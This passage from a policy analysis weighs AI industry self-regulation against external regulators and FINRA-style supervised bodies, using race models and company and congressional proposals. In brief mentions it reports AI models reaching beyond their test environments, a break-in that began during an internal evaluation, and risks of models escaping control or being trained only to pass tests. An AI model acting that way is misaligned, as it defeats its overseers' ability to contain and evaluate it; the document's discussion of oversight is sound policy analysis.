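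The administration thinks companies should set their own safety rules in advance, and officials should use existing law against those that do wrong. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies, and the task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them.

Meta's argument is more about power. In an August 2026 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the greatest danger is one government or company gaining too much control over AI. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. He proposes giving everyone the technology so that people can check one another. He also wrote that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American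 leadership at risk.

Meta would therefore keep the release decision inside the company. Its board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Zuckerberg's essay rejects government review before release and never mentions external audits, though Meta accepted an auditor when it signed the accord about seven weeks later. Zuckerberg does offer to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials could then prepare for a model's effects but would have no power to delay it.

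Zuckerberg's worry about centralization is a good reason to oppose a system in which one official decides who may build advanced AI, but a weaker reason to oppose a law like California's, which lets any number of companies release models as long as they publish and follow their frameworks. His remedy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Meta publishes the weights of some models (the numbers learned in training) so anyone can run and modify them, and it cannot take back a dangerous model once other people have copies.

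Critics also question Meta's motives. The newsletter Platformer notes that the company has created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. This is a reason to test Zuckerberg's claims against evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

Most of the other developers who signed the accord want more than self-regulation. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic favours an agency with the power to block dangerous releases, Google favours an industry-funded body under government supervision, and OpenAI favours state laws that require independent audits. Even Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

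### The argument in four premises

The holders rarely set out their reasoning in full, but their main claims fit together as follows:

1. Developers understand their own models better than anyone else does.
2. Developers can change their rules faster than legislators can change the law.
3. A serious accident would badly damage the company responsible, so developers have good reason to be careful.
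4. Companies can try out voluntary rules, and legislators can compare the results before making any of them binding.

Therefore, at least for now, developers should write and check their own safety rules.

If the premises are true, companies can regulate themselves and want to do it well, and the public loses little by waiting to make rules compulsory.

### Knowledge

A developer has a model's training data, its internal test results and the engineers who built it. It can also test the model before anyone outside the company can use it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Trump making a similar point after the signing: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Gallagher criticizes the companies' record but accepts that their deeper technical understanding made it reasonable to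 let them lead at first.

The obvious objection is that the people who know most about a model also have the most to gain from releasing it. A company that wants to launch next week may interpret an unclear test result too generously. Being good at measuring a risk also doesn't give a company the authority to accept it for other people.

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a regulator without developers' knowledge would make worse decisions, however good its motives. How much a regulator could learn is disputed, but Meta's proposal suggests that companies can share some of what they know. If a company can lend the government its unfinished models and engineers, it could also lend them to an inspector. Developers' knowledge gives them a strong claim to run the tests and explain the results, but a much weaker claim to keep the results to themselves.

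### Flexibility

A company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, while a statute can take years to pass and longer to amend. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave some evidence for this in September, when he told reporters that technological progress had helped make an earlier House task force's AI proposals "obsolete".

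Flexibility can also improve safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord leaves room for innovation, including better safety and security. A law requiring today's best method of screening a model's answers might keep companies using it after someone invents a better one.

A company that can strengthen its own rules quickly can also weaken them quickly, and it is most likely to want to when they become expensive. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Supporters of self-regulation can answer that some loosening is sensible, because early rules were partly guesswork and a company that learns a precaution is useless should be free to drop it.

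That answer is reasonable, but an outsider cannot easily tell a useless precaution from a merely inconvenient one. A law could keep most of the flexibility by letting companies tighten their rules at will but making them justify any loosening to someone else. Ball sees the open-ended wording of California's SB 53, a binding law, as a possible strength. He mainly argues against writing technical details into statutes, and legislators can avoid doing that without leaving companies to regulate themselves.

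### Self-interest

After an accident, a company might lose customers, investors and talented staff. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* similarly explains Trump's phrase "morally binding" as political, investor and reputational pressure without legal penalties. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further at the White House, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

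A company's interests can still conflict with the public's, because a disaster can do far more damage than the company is worth, and the company can lose only its own value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model a month early, and that doing so adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. Early release looks profitable to the company because its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, but the expected loss to everyone else is $5 billion. The company's managers could calculate perfectly and still make a choice that leaves society worse off.

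Defenders reasonably reply that companies do not collect all the benefits of their products either. If a month's earlier access were worth more than $3.5 billion to customers beyond what they paid, releasing early would be better for society in this example. A company that ignored those benefits might even be too cautious. But there is no reason to expect the benefits and harms that a company leaves out to cancel out, and the gap between the company's losses and the public's grows with the size of the disaster.

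Another reply is that an accident at one company would hurt the others. Angry voters might demand strict laws for the whole industry, so each company has a reason to watch its rivals. The accord's regular meetings would give them a chance to do so. But each company bears the burden of its own caution while its rivals share the benefit. Gallagher argues that a company that pauses voluntarily will fall behind those that do not.

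Developers' self-interest in being careful also depends partly on the law. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Investors worry about such claims because courts can enforce them, so defenders of self-regulation who cite the fear of lawsuits are relying on an outside body to make companies careful.

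### Experimentation

Nobody yet knows which safety rules work best. If OpenAI uses verbal thresholds and xAI uses a numerical one, legislators can see which is easier to apply before they impose either on everyone. The accord's signatories accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." California, New York and the European Union have already built their rules around the companies' frameworks, which shows that voluntary rules can lead to binding ones.

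Companies can also learn from failures that are not catastrophic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's language on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies agreed to controls against this kind of failure within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in.

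This kind of trial is less useful for the worst dangers. If six companies avoid catastrophe for two years, their rules may be good or they may have been lucky. A rule that fails badly could also do irreversible harm before anyone replaces it. Supporters of self-regulation can reply that a premature law carries risks too, since legislators might impose a bad rule on every company at once, while a bad voluntary rule may affect only one.

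This reply works best if the trial has an end and outsiders can see the results. The accord sets no date for deciding whether to make its steps law, and Trump opposes new federal legislation. Under the accord's four layers, auditors report to each company's board, but the company doesn't have to publish the reports. Publishing them would cost little and would let legislators compare the companies' controls, which is the main benefit claimed in this argument.

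## The case for an external regulator

Advocates of external regulation usually accept that developers know their models best, but they doubt that this knowledge is enough. Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company, a careful developer may lose business to a hasty one, and a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Many advocates add that a private company has no right to accept a serious risk on the public's behalf, however well it judges that risk. If these four claims hold, a public body should set binding safety rules for every developer and have the power to enforce them.

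### Harm to people outside the company

In economics, a "negative externality" is harm that a transaction does to people who took no part in it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money for itself and its customers, while people downstream get dirty water. An AI model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers does the same kind of harm, because the patients may never have dealt with the developer.

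*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies three features of frontier models that make harm hard to contain. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and escape notice. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely used. Models can also spread quickly, through theft, leaks or open release, to people who get around the safeguards. As an example of misuse, the paper cites researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper's 24 contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim.

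An externality does not by itself justify a regulator. Cars and alcohol also harm bystanders, and governments deal with that harm partly through taxes, compulsory insurance and lawsuits. These remedies work poorly when the damage would be too large for any company to pay for or impossible to undo. The externality argument for a regulator is therefore most persuasive for catastrophic risks and much weaker for a chatbot's everyday mistakes.

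### A race between two developers

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers are preparing similar models, and each can either take time over safety or rush. The table shows their earnings in invented units of profit. Each developer that rushes adds a 2% chance of a disaster costing the public 1,000, an expected public loss of 20.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10; the public loses nothing | A earns 5, B earns 14; expected public loss of 20 |
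| **A rushes** | A earns 14, B earns 5; expected public loss of 20 | A earns 8, B earns 8; expected public loss of 40 |

If B is careful, A earns 14 by rushing and only 10 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 8 by rushing and 5 by being careful. Rushing is therefore more profitable for each developer whatever the other does. Both rush and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had been careful. Including the public's expected loss of 40, the result is a net loss of 24, compared with a net gain of 20 if both had been careful.

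This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A's managers act on good intentions and choose to be careful while B rushes, A's profit falls by 3, B's rises to 14, and the public's expected loss halves.

A regulator can change the choice by fining developers that rush. Let F be the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches a developer that rushes. Against a careful rival, rushing now earns 14 − F, which is less than the 10 earned by being careful if F is above 4. Against a rival that rushes, it earns 8 − F, which is less than the 5 earned by being careful if F is above 3. An expected penalty above 4 makes care the better choice in both cases. With an expected penalty of 3.5, each developer would still rush if it expected its rival to be careful.

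If the regulator catches only 20% of rushed releases, the fine has to be above 20 for the expected fine to exceed 4. A fine that large is more than the 14 that a successful rusher earns, so a company might go bankrupt before it paid. If the regulator caught half of them, a fine above 8 would be enough. The power to inspect can therefore matter as much as the power to fine.

Once the expected penalty is high enough, neither developer rushes, so neither pays it. Both earn 10 instead of 8, which is one possible reason developers sometimes ask for binding rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety requirements, which would apply to a handful of well-resourced companies. A less flattering explanation is that companies expect regulation anyway and want to influence it.

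The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If customers avoided hasty products, so that a lone rusher earned only 9, care would be the best response to a careful rival, and two developers that trusted each other would not need a regulator. When Jensen Huang claims that safety and innovation do not conflict, he is in effect claiming that the real payoffs look like this. Competing repeatedly over many models can also encourage care, because each developer can threaten to rush from then on if the other does. A developer that rushes then gains 4 once but loses 2 in every later round, so care is the better choice if the developer expects more than two further rounds on average. But the threat works only if each can see whether the other took care, and if no single round is worth far more than the rest.

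### Two published models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, if teams do not care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

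If a team cuts its safety level slightly, it is more likely to win, but its victory is also more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at:

Safety level = µ / (e × n)

In this formula, n is the number of teams, and the teams take full precautions if the result is 1 or more. With µ at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

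In the two-developer game, the developers lose nothing in a disaster. In Armstrong's model, teams lose everything in a disaster and still skimp on safety, so competition can be dangerous even when no harm falls on outsiders. However, this model has no regulator, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them to reduce the danger. A regulator that licensed only two or three developers would also reduce the number of racers, but it would give those few the kind of concentrated power that Zuckerberg fears.

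They also found that if the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. A law that made developers publish the capabilities of unreleased models could therefore intensify the race. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint from OpenAI, raises the opposite concern, that developers and nations may compete harder without shared measurements of progress. A regulator could address both concerns by collecting capability results in confidence and publishing information about safeguards.

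*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulation helps. In its model, an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of losing everything in a setback. Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Rushing therefore leaves them worse off as a group if s × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so unsafe behaviour still dominates until p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

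If rushing makes developers 50% faster, the two limits are 33% and 78%:

- Below 33%, rushing is best for the racers as a group, and they rush. A rule that enforced caution would cost them benefits.
- Between 33% and 78%, caution would be better for the group, but developers rush anyway. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78%, developers are careful without a rule.

The middle range widens as more developers join the race, because a larger group is more likely to include one that rushes. In a long race, where income from intermediate products matters more than the final prize, developers may instead be too cautious when the danger is small. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks in that case.

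This finding supports opponents of regulation less than it may seem to, because the model measures social welfare by the racers' average payoff, not by harm to the public. The 2% risk in the two-developer game would fall far below the 33% limit, in the range where Han and colleagues warn against enforcing caution. Yet in that game the expected harm to the public is 20 for each developer that rushes. Their warning applies best to risks that developers mostly bear themselves. It is also hard to know which range real AI development falls into, since there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate p.

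The same model gives a reason to doubt that small fines would work. A developer that the regulator catches being unsafe loses its income for that round. In a short race this penalty changes neither limit, even if the developer loses its income in every later round too, because the final prize is worth so much more. A developer could treat any fine that left the prize untouched as a business expense. This favours giving a regulator some power over the release itself.

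### Judging one's own product

Even a developer with no rivals would have an interest in passing its own tests. Its staff choose which dangers to test for, how long to search and when to investigate a strange result further. These choices can favour release even if everyone is honest, because people who have spent a year on a model may find the reassuring explanation more plausible. In the policy framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "self-assessment is not enough".

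Hiring an outside evaluator does not remove the conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would publish any disagreement with the developer's own risk assessment. Eventually, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

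Developers' conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to judge their products, but a weaker reason for that judge to be a government agency, since an independent industry body might also qualify. Governments also have interests of their own. An administration that wants to stay ahead of China may be as keen on a quick release as the developer is, and officials who hope for jobs in the industry may go easy on it.

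### Who may accept a risk for the public

OpenAI says in its blueprint that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". Voters can replace legislators who accept too much risk on their behalf, and courts can review an agency's orders, but the public has no comparable power over a developer's board.

This argument supports public control over who makes the decision, but it does not require any particular kind of regulator. Congress could debate the matter and choose to leave safety to the companies, and that would also be a democratic decision. President Trump could likewise point out that voters elected him before he negotiated a voluntary accord. The argument is strongest against private control that continues only because legislators have failed to agree on an alternative.

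Another problem is that a model approved by one country's regulator could cause a disaster in another country. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic's answer includes global coordination around a standards body that could pause or slow model releases.

### Licences to release and to train

Anderljung and colleagues describe two levels of control. Under the first, a supervisory authority would enforce binding standards after a developer violates them. It could demand information, inspect sites, require audits, publicly name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. Under the second, a developer would need a licence before releasing a frontier model widely, and would lose the licence if it stopped meeting the standards. Drug companies face a similar requirement before they can sell a new medicine.

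Under a system of fines, the regulator has to discover violations. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that it took care before it can get a licence. In the two-developer game, a regulator that licensed only careful releases would remove the option of rushing, and the size of the fine would matter much less. This assumes that the regulator's staff can tell a careful application from a hasty one.

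A licence might also be necessary to develop a model, because thieves could steal it before its release, and a company might use it internally for months or never release it at all. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal evaluation, so a licence to release would not have covered it. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The United States already controls some research in this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

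Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other methods seem unable to control, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They warn that premature rules could lock in poor methods, hold back safety research and strengthen the largest companies, so they suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply. Microsoft made a broader proposal the same year. Pielemeier and colleagues note that it called for licensing both the release of powerful models and the data centres that train them.

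### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and for automated research that could make those dangers worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator the unredacted version and access to their most capable models.

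Anthropic wants the government to have some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but it offers a set of options instead of a single design. In the version it describes, an agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
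- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, ban it from releasing further covered models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, the agency could not block a model just because its own scientists thought it dangerous, if the developer and the evaluator both disagreed. The evaluator's judgment would then matter a great deal, and the rules against evaluator shopping would be essential.

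By November the proposal had narrowed. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has given members of Congress a private draft under which only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The draft would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a preliminary finding.

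Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The company has an obvious reason to want this protection after the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June. But the limit would help other developers too, because they would know which department could seek to stop them and on what grounds.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates some models before release under voluntary partnerships with developers. Congress would first give it a permanent legal basis, more money, specialist staff and access to classified computing. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend improvements. It would also certify private assessors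 to examine developers periodically, including their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

CAISI's role would be to evaluate and advise, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule would prevent an overworked CAISI from blocking a model through delay, but if Congress underfunded CAISI, the evaluation requirement could become almost meaningless.

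OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents federal testing as a way to prevent harm before it occurs, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Advice can prevent harm only if the developer follows it. In the two-developer game, the prospect of a critical CAISI report would reliably prevent rushing only if the embarrassment lowered a developer's payoff by more than 4. The plan also fits poorly with OpenAI's view that governments should determine the safeguards, because the company would still decide whether to expose the public to a risk that CAISI had identified. In September, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose giving an agency the power to order either.

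### Stronger powers proposed in Congress

Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September is closer to full licensing. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and the department could order a dangerous system modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.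 A ban goes beyond the usual case for a regulator, because a developer could not proceed even with evidence that its system was safe.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

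## The case for supervised self-regulation and outside audits

Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes the safety rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break them, while a public authority can reject or change its decisions. Supporters think this combines the developers' knowledge with the government's power to compel compliance.

### Enforced self-regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a version of this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under what they call enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules and submits them to a regulator, which approves them or sends them back to be strengthened. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and they must tell the regulator if managers refuse to correct a violation. The company can face legal penalties for breaking an approved rule.

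California's SB 53 only partly follows this arrangement, as no official has to approve a developer's framework before it becomes binding. European law comes closer because the Commission can reject a framework.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe an "enforcement pyramid" for how a regulator should respond to violations. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the bottom, because companies know that the regulator can reach the top. A regulator with only one drastic punishment is in a weaker position, because companies expect it to hesitate before ruining a large company over a modest violation.

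The United States has few tools in the middle of this pyramid for frontier AI. Officials can ask developers to cooperate or use export controls against them, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. State penalties fill only part of the gap.

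### How FINRA works

In American finance, an industry body writes one set of rules for all its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private organization that regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes a process with five main steps:

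1. Brokerage firms have to join. More than 3,000 belong, and industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.
2. FINRA writes the rules, which cover matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
3. The SEC reviews the rules. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.
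4. FINRA examines firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them permanently.
5. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. The SEC gained more authority to change the securities industry's rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. Cato describes this as a shift from holding power in reserve to taking a direct part in regulation.

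Scandals continued. In 1994, economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public. Bernie Madoff later ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm, and FINRA created a whistleblower office after it came to light. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, argues that a new organization can learn from these failures. The failures also suggest that an industry body needs a supervisor that keeps pushing it to improve.

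### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies less on law and more on each operator's fear of the others' mistakes. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. The whole industry suffered for one company's accident, and that December the operators set up INPO. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident anywhere could have threatened every plant in the country.

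INPO's main tool is peer review. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other operators visits each plant. They watch crews at work, interview employees and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. INPO gives the plant a rating and keeps the detailed report confidential. But chief executives learn about one another's ratings at private meetings, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The visitors also take useful ideas back to their own plants.

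Peer pressure can fail if managers are willing to ignore it. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. The commission had learned that operators were sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

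### What AI has and lacks

The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers coordinate some of their work on risk, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to either body. Thomas noted in April that every major American developer except xAI belonged to it.

| | FINRA | INPO | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary, but every nuclear operator belongs | Voluntary, and incomplete |
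| Public authority behind it | The SEC can change rules and punish firms directly | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut plants | No agency has general powers of either kind |
| Cost of poor conduct | Fines, suspension or a permanent bar | A poor rating, higher premiums and trouble with the regulator | Mostly reputation, with some state penalties |
| What inspectors examine | Firms' records and conduct | Plants at known sites | Software that developers can copy and use internally |

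AI developers share one incentive with nuclear operators, since a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost little business by helping another plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a safety technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it easier to sell. They would therefore have more reason than nuclear operators to keep such techniques to themselves.

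Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to delay their releases, regulators may treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Congress gave financial firms a legal basis for coordinating through FINRA, and Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for AI safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions. He fears that the leading firms would use them to keep out competitors. As a temporary solution, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

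An AI body would also be much smaller than FINRA, with perhaps a dozen members. A small group is easier for an agency and the public to watch, as Thomas points out, but each member would have far more influence over its rules than an ordinary brokerage has over FINRA's.

An industry body can stop its members from undercutting one another and still neglect harm to everyone else. In the earlier two-developer game, compulsory membership could end the race, because a rule requiring care would raise each developer's profit from 8 to 10 and both would vote for it. But suppose careful releases still carried some risk, and a further safeguard would cost each developer 1 and reduce the public's expected loss by 10. Neither developer would vote for the safeguard, even though its benefit would be five times its total cost.

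The supervisor therefore needs the power to add rules as well as to reject them. Thomas contrasts the SEC, which can write a rule itself, with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can order the body that oversees the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot impose consequences if the response is poor. Thomas would let an AI supervisor set a deadline and then impose its own rule if the industry's proposal was inadequate. This would also give developers a reason to make serious proposals, since they would prefer to write the rule themselves.

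### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The standards body would be federally supervised and funded mostly by industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would set the capability thresholds that made a model "frontier-class", and smaller developers' models below those thresholds would be exempt.

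At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, and might update its tests every three months. It would eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance, so that they could not train models just to pass them. Once the process proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

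Under the plan, the power to block releases would come only in the second stage. Hassabis has a reasonable argument for this order, because a compulsory test that does not work could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. But he does not say who would decide that the process was ready, or by what date. Developers that opposed the second stage could therefore delay it by continuing to find faults in the first.

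### Google's self-certification

Less than three weeks earlier, Google had published a weaker proposal, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO would set standards and could pay salaries high enough to attract AI specialists. Google's precedents include FINRA and the American Medical Association, but the AMA is a poor fit because doctors can practise without joining it.

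Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as certification rather than a discretionary government power to block releases. A signed statement has some value, especially if lying in it carries a penalty, but Google specifies none. A developer could also attest honestly and still release a dangerous model if its framework had missed the danger.

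Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that the companies would help to pay for FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He also worries about Google's request that the board balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make delay look like a threat to the country. Thomas's design would reduce the first problem by giving independent governors a majority of two or three seats and charging the fees to companies that sell computing power instead of directly to AI developers. The computing companies would pass on the cost, but no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. The separation would be incomplete because Google both sells computing power and builds models.

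### A supervisor or a new agency

Thomas accepts that a public agency could in theory have the same money, staff and flexibility as an industry body. But he estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn that much. He adds that Congress has never given a direct regulator all the advantages it has given industry bodies. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since some federal bank regulators already collect their budgets from banks and pay more than the normal government scale, though far less than $1 million.

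Thomas also argues that a private body would be more politically independent than an agency. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss a private body's board. This independence would protect safety rules from a president who wanted a favoured company's model released early. It would also put the people who write the rules further from voters' control, so anyone who supports regulation on democratic grounds should want the supervisor to keep the final decision.

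For now, the industry's plan has no supervisor. In July, the administration was considering a FINRA-style body under the SEC, which knows how to oversee industry regulators but lacks the expertise to test models for biological or cyber threats. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, hoping to launch by early 2027. OpenAI has confirmed that they are working on a standards body, but the details come from unnamed sources.

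Such a body could still be useful if it agreed on common tests or certified competent auditors. But it would be collective self-regulation, and a member that found a rule too expensive could leave. Even if the body were modeled on FINRA, its decisions would not be binding as FINRA's are unless Congress made membership compulsory and gave an agency power over the rules.

### What an auditor can check

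Most versions of supervised self-regulation depend on outside auditors, but "audit" can refer to several different jobs. Suppose a developer's framework requires testing every new model with 200 questions about biological weapons and adding safeguards if the model answers more than 20 correctly.

A compliance audit checks whether the company followed this process. The auditor would look for records of all 200 questions, count the correct answers and, if the model exceeded the limit, confirm that the safeguards were in place. Accountants already do similar work, and two competent auditors should usually agree. But a company could pass the audit even if the questions were far too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

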